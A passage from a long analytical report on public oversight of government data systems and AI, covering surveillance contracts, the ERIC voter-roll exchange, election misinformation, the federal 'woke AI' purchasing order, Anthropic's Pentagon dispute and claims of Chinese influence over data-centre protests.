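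Antisemites used the dispute to spread conspiracy theories about Jews. That same month Jake Shields, a conspiracy theorist, said on a podcast that Jewish people wanted everyone else "to live as slaves" and named Palantir as one of the means. Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist and Holocaust denier, has been among the company's most prominent critics on the right. Some of what he says about it is true, including that CIA money helped to start it. VanDowe and Van Bloem, in *President mass surveillance*, collected Shields's remark and many others for Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. Such a collection shows that the claims circulate, but not how many people believe them. The claims can still do harm, because a company that prefers not to answer a senator's questions about Medicaid records can point out that Fuentes talks about the same subject.

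### Comparing the local and federal levers

| | Flock cameras | Palantir and federal records |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end the contract | Thousands of councils, sheriffs and state agencies | Federal agencies, which answer to the president |
| What residents can see | Cameras on poles, some search logs | Little without a lawsuit or a leak |
| Action in Congress | Investigation, hearings and bills from both parties | Letter from ten Democrats |
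| Lawsuits | Conflicting rulings on warrants | Limits on sharing Medicaid data, then a pause |
| Result by late 2026 | More than 200 cancellations, some with new rules | Software still in use |

The table gives weaker support than it seems to for the idea that shared distrust works where an elected body holds the contract. Flock serves more than 5,000 communities, so the 214 departures since 2021 are about 4% of them. If the federal government had been as likely to cancel as the average Flock customer, Palantir would still have had about a 96% chance of keeping its contract. With thousands of separate contracts, some cancellations will happen even if each council is hard to persuade.

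An elected body isn't strictly necessary either, since sheriffs in Florida and the governor of Texas acted without a council vote. The federal agencies also answer to an elected official, but that official ordered the data merging and wants it to continue. In each successful local campaign, somebody could end the arrangement alone and had no great stake in keeping it. Tempe's contract, for example, was worth $80,000.

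Local contracts also give opponents a practical advantage because they expire. In Albany and Columbus, the cameras would have gone if officials had done nothing, so supporters had to win a vote to keep them. A council member who fears deportations and one who fears gun registries can both vote no without agreeing on anything else. In Congress, the system keeps running if lawmakers do nothing, so its opponents have to agree on the text of a law to stop it.

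Councils had not always used this power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) describes how suppliers got contracts onto consent agendas, the lists of routine items that a council approves together without debate, and used cooperative purchasing deals to avoid competitive bidding. The backlash made councils debate purchases they had previously approved without discussion, which improved oversight even in places that then kept the cameras.

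Visibility is a rival explanation for the difference. Guariglia thinks Flock attracted the anger partly because people notice its cameras everywhere once they know what they look like. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told NPR that integrated police systems combining cameras, drones and facial recognition worry him far more than plate readers alone, yet they have drawn almost no large protest. City governments buy those systems too, so the power to cancel does not seem enough to explain the revolt against Flock.

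Cancelling Flock cameras gives a city's residents only limited protection. *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores Them* (Charles, 2026) reports that cameras stayed active in Minnesota cities that had cancelled, while the cities argued with Flock about removal. Cameras in the next town can also still record a Tempe resident, and only a state or federal rule could protect residents outside their own city.

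On the federal side, nearly all the critics with official power were Democrats. The right-wing critics quoted by Mediaite and by VanDowe and Van Bloem are podcasters, broadcasters and a former official, none of whom could call a hearing. Wyden was the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, but the minority party cannot normally force a company to answer. American Oversight, a watchdog group, has had to sue for records on the administration's use of Palantir tools. Palantir has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, according to Hoodline's *Palantir Hires Ex-Senator Jon Tester as Democrats Prepare Scrutiny Push*.

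The only binding restraint came from the attorneys general, who did not need help from Bannon or anyone else on the right. They all belonged to one party, but their claim concerned named files and a written order, so a judge could test it. The order has been harder to enforce than to obtain. In July an ICE official told the court that staff had deleted the file containing millions of names. A day later the agency searched again and found that half a dozen users still had a copy.

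## False claims about election systems

American election offices mostly use ordinary software to keep databases of registered voters, compare those databases, and scan and count ballots. Little of it is modern AI, but it is still algorithmic government, and conspiracy theories about it have circulated long enough for reporters and researchers to document their effect on oversight. Critics of Flock's cameras could often point to a logged search or a false alert. Campaigners against a system for comparing voter rolls relied largely on untrue claims, but nine states still left the system.

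### How states compare voter rolls

Voters who move from Ohio to Texas rarely tell Ohio's election office, so their names stay on its list. States can find them by comparing lists, but two people may share a name and date of birth. Interstate Crosscheck, a program Kansas led from 2005, treated two records as a likely match if the full name and date of birth were the same. Suppose two states each have 1,000 voters with the same common name, born on dates spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. Those voters form a million cross-state pairs, of which about 46 will share a date of birth by chance. Also comparing the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, which have 10,000 possible values, reduces the expected number of false matches to about 0.005.

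Even with better data, election officials need to check with voters before removing them. In 2006 Kentucky compared its voter list with those of South Carolina and Tennessee, all of which included full Social Security numbers, and removed 8,105 people who seemed to have registered elsewhere more recently. According to the MIT Election Lab, 259 of them came to vote in the primary a month later. A court ordered Kentucky to restore everyone it had removed.

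Seven states founded the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit organisation, in 2012. ERIC's *How Does It Work* explains that members send in their voter lists and driving-licence records at least every 60 days. ERIC scrambles the sensitive numbers into codes so its software can compare the records without exposing those numbers. It lists voters who seem to have moved, died or registered twice and, after a federal election, people who may have voted in two states. Being listed does not remove anyone from the rolls, because officials check the list first and must at least contact anyone who appears to have moved.

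Members must also send registration instructions to people who seem eligible but have not registered. Republican officials valued the cleaner lists, while Democratic officials valued the registration mailings. At its peak in 2022, ERIC had more than 30 members, split almost evenly between Republican-led and Democratic-led states.

### The campaign against ERIC

In January 2022 the Gateway Pundit, a far-right website, began publishing articles that called ERIC a left-wing registration drive funded by the billionaire George Soros to help Democrats win. NPR's *How the far right tore apart one of the best tools* (2023) analysed hundreds of thousands of posts on five social media sites popular with the far right and found that discussion of ERIC really began only after the first article.

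Both claims distorted something true. Soros's foundation had given money to the Pew Charitable Trusts, which helped set up ERIC, but member states fund and run it. ERIC did require states to send the postcards, and a critic could fairly object to the cost. But its list of unregistered people does not include party, race or age, so it gives officials no direct way to pick out Democrats.

Louisiana suspended its membership that month. Alabama left in January 2023, after Wes Allen won election as secretary of state on a promise to withdraw. Asked about Soros, Allen told NPR that "it really doesn't matter in my mind who funded ERIC". Florida, Missouri and West Virginia announced on 6 March 2023 that they were leaving, and Ohio, Iowa, Virginia and Texas had followed by July, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *Membership in Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC)* (2026).

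Officials in some of these states knew that the articles were false. The chief of staff to Missouri's secretary of state called the first one "horrible and misleading". A Texas official told a legislator's office that ERIC had helped flag more than 200,000 dead or duplicate voters in seven months, and that leaving would create opportunities for fraud. Votebeat's *Documents show Republican-led states struggling to clean voter rolls after leaving ERIC* (2023) describes the internal emails in which they made these statements. Political ambition probably explains the departures more than belief does. The secretaries of state in Missouri and West Virginia were running for governor, and people expected Ohio's, Frank LaRose, to seek a Senate seat.

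LaRose said that he had rejected the conspiracy theories and wanted ERIC to be more accountable. Other conservatives had similar complaints. *Maintaining Accurate Voter Registration Rolls* (von Spakovsky and Adams, 2023) argued for reforming or replacing ERIC because states cannot, on their own, find people registered in several states. J. Christian Adams had once called ERIC "diabolical", and the Gateway Pundit drew heavily on his work. He told NPR that he never meant for states to leave, and that the rush to do so would cause fraud "to flourish". *The Great Exit* (Greibrok and Stahr, 2023), however, argued that states should leave because ERIC had failed to keep lists accurate.

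Election directors from every ERIC member state backed a compromise that would let each state use the data as it liked, without the postcard rule. But the false claims had made a reasonable reform look like a concession to conspiracy theorists, and some Democratic officials resisted it. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said it felt as though ERIC had a gun to its head. Florida, Missouri and West Virginia left before the board could vote, and the plan failed without them.

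### What the departures cost

ERIC publishes the number of voters who seem to have moved from one member to another each year. The averages below divide that total by the number of states covered, counting Washington, D.C., as a state.

| Year | States covered (plus D.C.) | Apparent movers between members | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28 | 3.49 million | 120,000 |
| 2022 | 31 | 2.43 million | 76,000 |
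| 2023 | 28 | 1.53 million | 53,000 |
| 2024 | 21 | 0.70 million | 32,000 |
| 2025 | 21 | 0.64 million | 29,000 |

The total fell by 82% in four years, but departures explain only part of the drop. It had already fallen by 30% in 2022, when only Louisiana had left. New members' first reports may include years of old moves, which would have inflated the 2021 figure. Still, ERIC loses more than one state's data with each departure, because it can detect a move between states only if both are members. Going from 32 members to 25 cuts the number of possible pairs from 496 to 300. Losing Florida and Texas probably mattered more than losing an average member, since so many Americans move there.

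While Virginia belonged to ERIC, its Department of Elections' *Annual List Maintenance Report* for 2021–22 described ERIC's data to legislators as "significantly better" than what other exchanges offered, for a yearly fee of $37,644. After leaving, the state spent $32,405 within two months on federal death records and a contractor to match them to its voter list. This replaced one of the seven reports ERIC had provided. Virginia also signed separate agreements with 10 states and Washington, D.C., whereas ERIC had given it data from 30 states and D.C. American Oversight found that Virginia and Kentucky had exchanged data only once since signing their agreement in March 2024.

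Yet Virginia's voter list did not obviously get worse. The state sent 69,528 cancellation forms to voters' out-of-state addresses in 2021–22 and, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Annual List Maintenance Report* (2025), 72,681 in 2024–25. The later total came from two mailings, but paper shortages had limited the state to one in 2022, so the comparison does not clearly favour either side.

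Counts of cancelled registrations are even less useful. Virginia cancelled 76,166 in 2021–22 and 340,394 in 2024–25, but the increase does not show that the state did better alone. Of the later cancellations, 221,072 came from clearing out inactive voters, which federal law allows only after two general elections. That number was unusually high because the state had sent its 2020 notices late.

*The Challenges of Voter List Maintenance After a State Leaves ERIC* (Manion and Kimball, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 election officials in six states. It finds that the main drawback of leaving was the extra work needed to keep voter lists accurate. The officials consistently reported this extra work, but they disagreed about whether the lists had become less accurate. Every local official said that the state had not consulted them about leaving, although politicians justified the decision by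 the quality of list maintenance. Everyone who gave an opinion on rejoining was in favour. The interviews are few and the findings preliminary.

### The replacements

The largest replacement for ERIC is the Alabama Voter Integrity Database, which now covers eleven states, including six that left ERIC. Its agreements generally set no timetable for sharing data, and it has no technical staff to help with matching. Manion and Kimball think it resembles Crosscheck, which struggled to match records accurately.

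Some states also turned to SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status that the Trump administration expanded to screen voter rolls. SAVE can check citizenship but cannot show whether a Texas voter is also registered in Ohio. Texas, which had left ERIC after activists warned that it endangered voters' privacy, ran its entire roll of more than 18 million voters through the federal database and in October 2025 sent counties a list of potential non-citizens. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that hundreds of the listed voters had registered through the state's driving-licence agency, which requires proof of citizenship.

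Courts have ruled both ways on the federal project. The Supreme Court ruled in favor of the expanded SAVE in September 2026, though Votebeat (2026) expected the ruling to have little effect on that year's midterms. Weeks later, a federal judge declared the administration's collection of state voter data for Homeland Security illegal, according to News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

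Virginia rejoined ERIC on 30 April 2026 under Democratic governor Abigail Spanberger, and state law now requires it to remain a member, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Virginia Resumes Membership in Multistate Data Sharing Compact* (2026). None of the other eight states that left had returned by late September.

### Voting machines in 2020 and Starlink in 2024

After the 2020 election, Donald Trump and many other Republicans claimed that the count was rigged. One popular version was that Dominion Voting Systems machines had switched votes to Joe Biden. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said there was no evidence that any voting system had lost or changed votes, Logically Facts notes. Judges rejected dozens of lawsuits, and audits found no widespread fraud, according to The Washington Post (2022). Georgia's hand count of every presidential ballot confirmed Biden's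 win. Even a review commissioned by Republican state senators in Arizona found slightly more votes for Biden than the official count. In 2023 Fox News paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over its broadcasts.

None of this ended the doubts among Trump's supporters. NPR reported in mid-2023 that most Republican voters still did not think Biden had won legitimately, although that finding covers doubts about far more than voting machines. In 2022, dozens of Republicans who denied the result won nominations for offices with authority over elections.

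In 2024, some social media users on the left claimed that Elon Musk had used Starlink, his satellite internet service, to change votes in Trump's favour. Some rural counties did use Starlink to reach their electronic poll books, ABC News reported, but staff use poll books to check voters in, not to count votes. Election officials and security experts told PolitiFact (2024) that there was no evidence of fraud involving Starlink.

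Others on the left pointed to a precinct in Rockland County, New York, where Trump beat Kamala Harris by 552 votes to 0 while the Democratic senator, Kirsten Gillibrand, won easily. PolitiFact's *Why did Kamala Harris get zero votes in this NY precinct?* explains that the area has a large Orthodox and Hasidic Jewish population that often votes as a bloc for candidates its rabbis endorse. Supporters of both parties similarly misread split votes. Right-leaning commentators asked how Kari Lake could lose Arizona's Senate race while Trump won the state, and left-leaning ones asked how Trump could win Michigan and Wisconsin while Democrats won their Senate races.

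PolitiFact found that the claims on the left spread much less widely than those on the right had after 2020. Republican claims of cheating mostly faded once Trump was winning, which fits the research on conspiracy beliefs among losing parties. But losing cannot explain why Trump's defeat produced a movement and Harris's produced only scattered posts. The obvious difference is that Trump refused to concede and pressed Georgia's officials to "find" votes, whereas Harris conceded the day after the election. Two elections cannot prove that the candidates' conduct explains the gap, and some Democrats may have trusted election officials more to begin with.

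### The flood of records requests

Many people who doubted the 2020 election result looked for proof. In August 2022 Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer and Trump ally, urged followers to request "cast vote records", the electronic records of how each ballot was marked, from every election office in the country. Requests began arriving immediately, and almost all of those sent to Jackson County, Oregon, used the same or nearly the same wording, according to the National Association of Counties.

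An Oregon clerk told Gronke and Manson, in *The Impact of Public Records Requests on Local Election Officials*, that the office used to get two or three records requests in an election cycle and now got two or three a day. Some activists asked Oregon clerks about polling places, which the state doesn't have because it votes by mail. CEIR (2024), a non-profit group that works with election officials, describes one request for which nearly half an office's staff spent four days scanning 20,000 documents. Some officials in Florida and Michigan said they spent between 25% and more than 70% of their time on requests.

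National figures are less dramatic. Shelley Kimball's *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials* reports that in a 2024 survey, 62% of local officials agreed that unduly burdensome requests significantly impeded their work. About 37% said that at least half of the requests they received were unduly burdensome, and 13% said that none were. The officials were judging requests they had to answer themselves, and some may find any request a burden. But 72% said that a few requests took a disproportionate amount of time, which suggests that a handful of determined people can occupy much of an office's staff time.

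The requesters' defence that public records belong to the public is a serious one. Jim Womack's North Carolina group has filed requests in 80 of the state's 100 counties. He told PBS in *Public records requests create challenges for North Carolina’s election system, workers* (2024) that they had helped uncover votes cast in the names of dead people and by non-residents. The article reports that federal prosecutors charged 38 non-citizens in the state with illegal voting, but the last of those charges date from 2020, two years before the group began filing requests.

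Records requests have exposed real faults in election systems. In 2017 they showed that Crosscheck kept voters' data on an insecure server and that officials emailed each other the passwords. The names, birth dates and partial Social Security numbers of 945 voters became public, and Kansas suspended the programme in 2019 after a lawsuit. Requests by American Oversight also produced the emails showing that officials had privately defended ERIC before their states left it. In both cases the requesters could use the records to answer a specific question, such as who could open a file or what an official had been told. Apart from Womack's claim, these accounts of the mass requests describe no comparable discovery.

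Votebeat reports that activists sometimes misdescribed the records they received, which created more work for the officials who had to correct the errors. An office learns no more from dozens of copies of the same template request than from one. Like other false alarms, such requests take up time that officials could give to well-founded complaints.

### More audits and paper ballots

Suspicion of voting machines has also done much good. For years, computer scientists and activists warned that nobody could recount votes cast on paperless machines, and in 2019 a federal judge ordered Georgia to stop using them after voters sued. Chris Krebs, who ran CISA during the 2020 election, estimated that 95% of that year's ballots had a paper record, up from about 82% in 2016. Georgia could count by hand in 2020 only because its new machines printed paper ballots.

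Those gains came before the claims about Dominion, from critics who named a defect that an engineer could confirm. The later wave of claims deserves some credit too. WMAZ, a Georgia television station, traces the state's full hand audit to Trump's false claims, and in 2021 Texas passed a law requiring the state to audit elections in four randomly chosen counties every two years. Such audits are police-patrol oversight, which can find errors regardless of which party they helped.

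However, eight states are still outside ERIC, and election offices have lost staff time. Federal help with both problems has also weakened. In December 2025 the Election Assistance Commission's *Best Practices* (2025) advised offices on coping with the rise in records requests. Seven months later Trump dismissed all of the commission's members, leaving it without the quorum it needs to act (Huseman, 2026, *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*).

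The losses since 2020 look larger than the gains, because states could have adopted audits without leaving ERIC. Audits of the count also cannot replace ERIC. A recount in Texas would check whether the machines had read the ballots correctly, but it would not detect that someone had already voted in Florida.

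## Officials who cast critics or safeguards as partisan or foreign plots

Governments also suspect their critics. The Australian minister whose office released Robodebt claimants' files treated complaints about the scheme's arithmetic as a partisan attack, and American officials of both parties have since raised fears that they would do something similar. Unlike citizens, officials can act on their suspicions by cancelling contracts and opening investigations.

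### The Disinformation Governance Board

On 27 April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), under President Biden, disclosed that it had set up a Disinformation Governance Board. DHS said the board would coordinate its agencies' existing work against false information related to security, such as Russian propaganda and the lies that smugglers tell migrants about the border. The board was also supposed to write rules protecting free speech and privacy in that work. It had no power to investigate anyone or remove anything from the internet.

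Republicans called the Department of Homeland Security's Disinformation Governance Board a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They objected to its director, Nina Jankowicz, who in 2020 had cast doubt on reports about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The laptop turned out to be genuine. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also asked the department to reconsider.

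The fear was exaggerated, but the department had given people some reason for it. In February 2022 a DHS terrorism bulletin had listed false or misleading narratives that undermine public trust in government institutions as one cause of a heightened threat. An Australian official could have applied that description in 2017 to people who correctly said that officials were hiding Robodebt's illegality.

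The department paused the board on 18 May, three weeks after disclosing it, and Jankowicz resigned. In June two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Josh Hawley, published internal documents from a whistleblower, including notes for a planned meeting with Twitter about cooperation against disinformation. Their party was in the minority, so they relied on the leak for documents they could not subpoena themselves. In July the department's outside advisers concluded that it did not need the board, and the department closed it on 24 August.

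Criticism therefore worked much faster here than in most of the other cases. There is no sign that the board ever acted against a critic. But the department's work on disinformation continued, and closing the board removed the body that was supposed to write the protections for speech. That same August, the department's inspector general reported that the department lacked a unified strategy for countering disinformation campaigns. Congress still had to find out what the individual agencies were doing.

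### The order against "woke AI"

Three years later the Trump administration accused AI companies of building left-wing politics into their products. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), printed in the Federal Register, which covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Agencies may buy only models developed in line with two principles:

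- *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality* means that a model does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

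Trump told an AI summit that day that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order gives more specific reasons. According to its text, one image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Another model refused to make pictures celebrating white people but made them for other groups. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

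The first of these was a real fault, and it led Google to pause Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024. A museum or school of any political leaning would have had reason to complain. The order's remedy is also milder than its language. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the instructions and tests that shape a model, and the order directs officials to avoid demanding trade secrets where possible.

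The White House Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing rules that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how it built and tested the model, guides for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies that want more assurance can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and under the order it must then pay for removing its product. The rules exempt national security systems and lapse after two years unless the office renews them. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) instructed its contracting staff to put the two principles into all new solicitations and orders for LLMs.

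### How bias testing became a party matter

The main objection is that the order made testing for bias a partisan issue. "Bias" can mean that a model favours one side in politics or treats people differently because of their race or sex. Testers can look for both by sending a model pairs of requests that differ in one respect. If a model refuses 40 of 500 requests to argue for Republican policies and 10 of 500 matching requests for Democratic ones, its refusal rates are 8% and 2%, and anyone with the list of requests can repeat the test. The same method detects racial bias if the tester changes only the name of a benefits applicant, from one common among white Americans to one common among black Americans.

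The order deals with both kinds inconsistently under the heading of DEI. It condemns discrimination by race or sex, which supports the second test, but it also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas that distort AI. A company that corrects for racial differences in its model may wonder whether it is removing discrimination or adding ideology. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published the same day, added to the doubt by recommending that the government delete references to DEI and misinformation from its standard guide to AI risks.

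The budget office's version is less partisan. It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and its example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, which would catch a slant in either direction. It also lets agencies ask whether a vendor has changed its model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, such as a state law against discrimination by algorithms. Disclosing such a change carries no penalty, but a vendor could reasonably guess that the administration would dislike it.

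The documented effects on oversight are new paperwork and a new channel for complaints. Agency staff can now report answers that break the rules, including plain factual errors, since the first principle requires truthfulness. The guidance doesn't give this right to citizens who receive a wrong answer. Agencies don't have to publish the reports or the vendors' test results, so legislators and journalists learn little from them.

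The fear is that companies will quietly stop testing for racial bias. Comparing vendors' published test reports from before and after the order would show whether they did. Even if the order works well, it does little about the systems behind the scandals described earlier. Its main rules apply to LLMs that agencies buy, and agencies decide whether to extend those rules to other AI, such as a model that scores claimants for fraud. Lawfare, citing the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, notes that federal agencies are using LLMs for more of their work, so the order will matter more over time.

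### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the administration called Anthropic's safeguards "woke". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

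Pentagon officials said they had no intention of doing either. They said mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and the department had its own policy on autonomous weapons. They objected to the principle that a private supplier could decide which lawful operations the armed forces carried out. An elected government, unlike a company's managers, answers to voters for its use of force.

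Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei also argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision. The Pentagon had threatened to declare the company a security risk and also to force it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Amodei called the two threats contradictory.

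About an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. After the deadline, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. If the Pentagon only disliked the terms, it could have ended the contract and bought another model. The label also put pressure on other military contractors to drop the company.

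In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Neither court had given a final ruling by then.

The Pentagon's assurance that it would follow the law doesn't address Amodei's complaint that the law allows too much. But a vendor's terms are a poor substitute for oversight, because the company can change them on its own and cannot require a general to explain his decisions. The budget office had treated such terms as normal two months earlier, when it told agencies to collect every vendor's acceptable use policy.

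Congress had not settled how far agencies may use AI to analyse data they have bought about Americans, and the dispute brought that question into the open. There were fears that other suppliers would give up their limits to avoid the same treatment, but the early evidence is mixed. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline and said that the agreement included similar limits. The "woke" label does not seem to have divided voters along party lines, since Anthropic's reputation differed little by party in the Harris Poll.

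### The claim that China is behind opposition to data centres

The accusation of a foreign plot concerns the data centres that AI runs on, not the government's own use of AI. Many towns have fought over these large buildings full of computers because of the electricity and land they need. Residents usually take their objections to a council or planning board, so attacking their motives also affects local oversight.

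Republicans in Congress took up the claim in early June 2026. TechRadar reported that Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to the FBI's director about evidence that they said "strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns against American AI. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, according to *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), a release from his office. Trump denied that month that China was behind the opposition.

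In a letter of 21 July, Representative Gooden's office (2026) asked the department to examine, among other things, whether groups active on AI were properly disclosing money from adversarial governments. That month David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, complained that American politicians were banning new data centres while Chinese models caught up.

By September Trump had changed his mind. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026), a critical newsletter report, says he posted on the 14th that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He described people who warn about AI or object to data centres in their neighbourhood as revolutionaries for an evil cause. On the 19th he wrote that the government would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD" actors. The quoted posts contain no evidence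 for these claims.

### What the evidence supports about China

Trump and his allies have treated several different claims as one. China may benefit from opposition to data centres without causing it, may try to encourage it and fail, or may be secretly directing it. The evidence differs for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| China gains if America builds fewer data centres | The two countries compete in AI, and China subsidises its own centres | A benefit is not proof of a plot |
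| Money from abroad reaches some opponents | Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, has funded left-wing non-profits | Funding does not show who decides what the groups campaign on |
| China-linked accounts stir up opposition | OpenAI found such an operation | OpenAI also found that it had little success |
| China is the cause of the opposition | None of substance | Opposition is far wider than the groups or accounts named |

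Cotton's main example was Singham's network, which he accused of spending years on material against American AI infrastructure, with the Chinese government as its "ultimate paymaster". The funding of some groups is well documented, but the Chinese government's alleged role is not. Singham told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he did not take instructions from any government. Fox News (2026) reported that lawmakers in both houses had opened inquiries into whether the non-profits should register as foreign agents.

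In the same letter, Senator Tom Cotton's office extended the accusation to a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on the existential threat of AI. It complained that two of the four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates", one of them a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But the panel discussed dangers from AI itself, and it was public, so anyone who wanted to answer the speakers could have done so without an investigation.

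The influence operation is better evidence, since OpenAI could see what the accounts did with its product. OpenAI depends on data centres and gains if people think Beijing is behind the protests, so its finding that the operation had little success is more credible than it would be from a campaign group. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, cites a precedent. In 2022, covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to encourage opposition to plants that process rare earths, metals used in electronics. Owen (2026), in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, likewise argues that actors linked to the Communist Party have "aggressively amplified" American opponents, though this implies that those opponents already existed.

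*AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning* (Mills, 2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. Even if Chinese messages had created one in ten of those opponents, which would be an extraordinary success, about 64% of Americans would have been opposed without them. The opponents also come from more than one side, and neither side's opposition requires a foreign government to explain it. TechRadar's headline put the share of opposition headed by Republicans at 55%, though its article also mentions investigations that point to environmentalists and Democrats.

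The opponents' complaints about data centres also make sense without a foreign plot. Fox News described "pro-China protestors" who had seized on rising electricity bills, but it also reported that Cotton had introduced legislation to let data centres build power systems separate from the grid that households use. This suggests he did not think Beijing had invented voters' worries about the grid.

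### The Justice Department's notice

On 16 September, two days after Trump's first posts, the Justice Department published a notice on two laws covering foreign agents. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work for a foreign principal, which can be a government, a company or an individual, to register and disclose that work. Section 951 of the federal criminal code covers agents of foreign governments who act without notifying the attorney general, and prosecutors mostly use it in cases that resemble spying. The law firm Wiley explains the difference in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert published the same day.

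Klippenstein read the notice as a threat to AI's critics and overstated it by writing that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public must notify the government. Everything-PR's *DOJ FARA Warning* (2026), an article for public relations firms that relies on the law firm Paul Hastings, reports that the notice names nobody and announces no charges. The notice mentions public demonstrations, but only those a person carries out as a foreign power's agent. The department added that political beliefs would not decide whom it prosecuted.

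The legal duty to register depends on who asked for the activity, who directs it and who pays for it. A resident who speaks against a data centre at a council meeting does not have to notify the government, even if a thousand Chinese accounts repeat her speech. A group does not have to register just because it accepts a foreign donor's grant, but it may have to if the donor asks it to hold a rally against the data centre and directs how it does so.

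The timing suggests a link with AI but doesn't prove one. On the same day, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused the anti-war group CodePink and other organisations of serving as "Trojan horses" for foreign interests (Mizell and Dorgan, 2026, *Lawmakers say they are standing at the gates against 'Trojan horses'*). Congress had been asking for more FARA cases on several subjects for months. The notice may have been a response to that pressure, to Trump's posts, or to both.

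The administration had also made foreign influence harder to investigate. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal cases under the two laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage and disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, according to Everything-PR. The task force could have helped investigate whether China was funding protests. Inside Political Law, a blog by the law firm Covington, called the notice unusual and a possible sign of more enforcement.

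### Effects on protest and oversight

The effects so far are modest and mostly concern lawyers and lobbyists. Everything-PR, for example, offered its readers a six-step plan for responding to the notice. The larger fear is that residents will avoid planning board meetings for fear of an FBI inquiry, and that councils will then hear less about noise, water and electricity. Comparing attendance and written objections at planning hearings before and after 14 September would give some idea of whether this has happened. Polls wouldn't show this, because people can still oppose a data centre without speaking up.

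The companies' own lobbying adds to the fear. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported in November that AI industry groups had spent months seeking wider powers for companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about US citizens. The groups also want the government to classify AI facilities as critical infrastructure. Protecting such sites is a reasonable aim, since people do attack infrastructure, including police cameras around Atlanta. The word "dissenters" in the headline is a prediction about how officials would use the information.

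The Justice Department's notice also invites the public to tell the FBI about undisclosed foreign control. Like other fire-alarm oversight, this relies on the public to report problems, but it targets critics instead of the government. It works only if people report evidence such as a payment or an instruction. If people reported every campaign that the president had called treasonous, the reports would help the FBI no more than blanket partisan objections help an auditor.

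## Telling legitimate scrutiny from misinformation

An Australian who claimed in 2017 that officials were hiding the illegality of Robodebt was right, while an American who claimed in 2020 that officials were hiding the rigging of voting machines was wrong. Both alleged a secret plot, and in both cases an official body had examined the system and found no such plot. Auditors and journalists have to judge such claims long before a court or inquiry settles them, and philosophers disagree about how far anyone can do so without examining the evidence.

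### Judging claims as a class or one by one

Generalists hold that people can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones. Particularists deny this and judge each theory on its own evidence. Taylor and Buenting (2010), in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*, drew the distinction and took the particularist side. They argued that evidence they call fortuitous data can make it rational to suspect a conspiracy. Their example is Watergate, the burglary and cover-up that forced Richard Nixon to resign.

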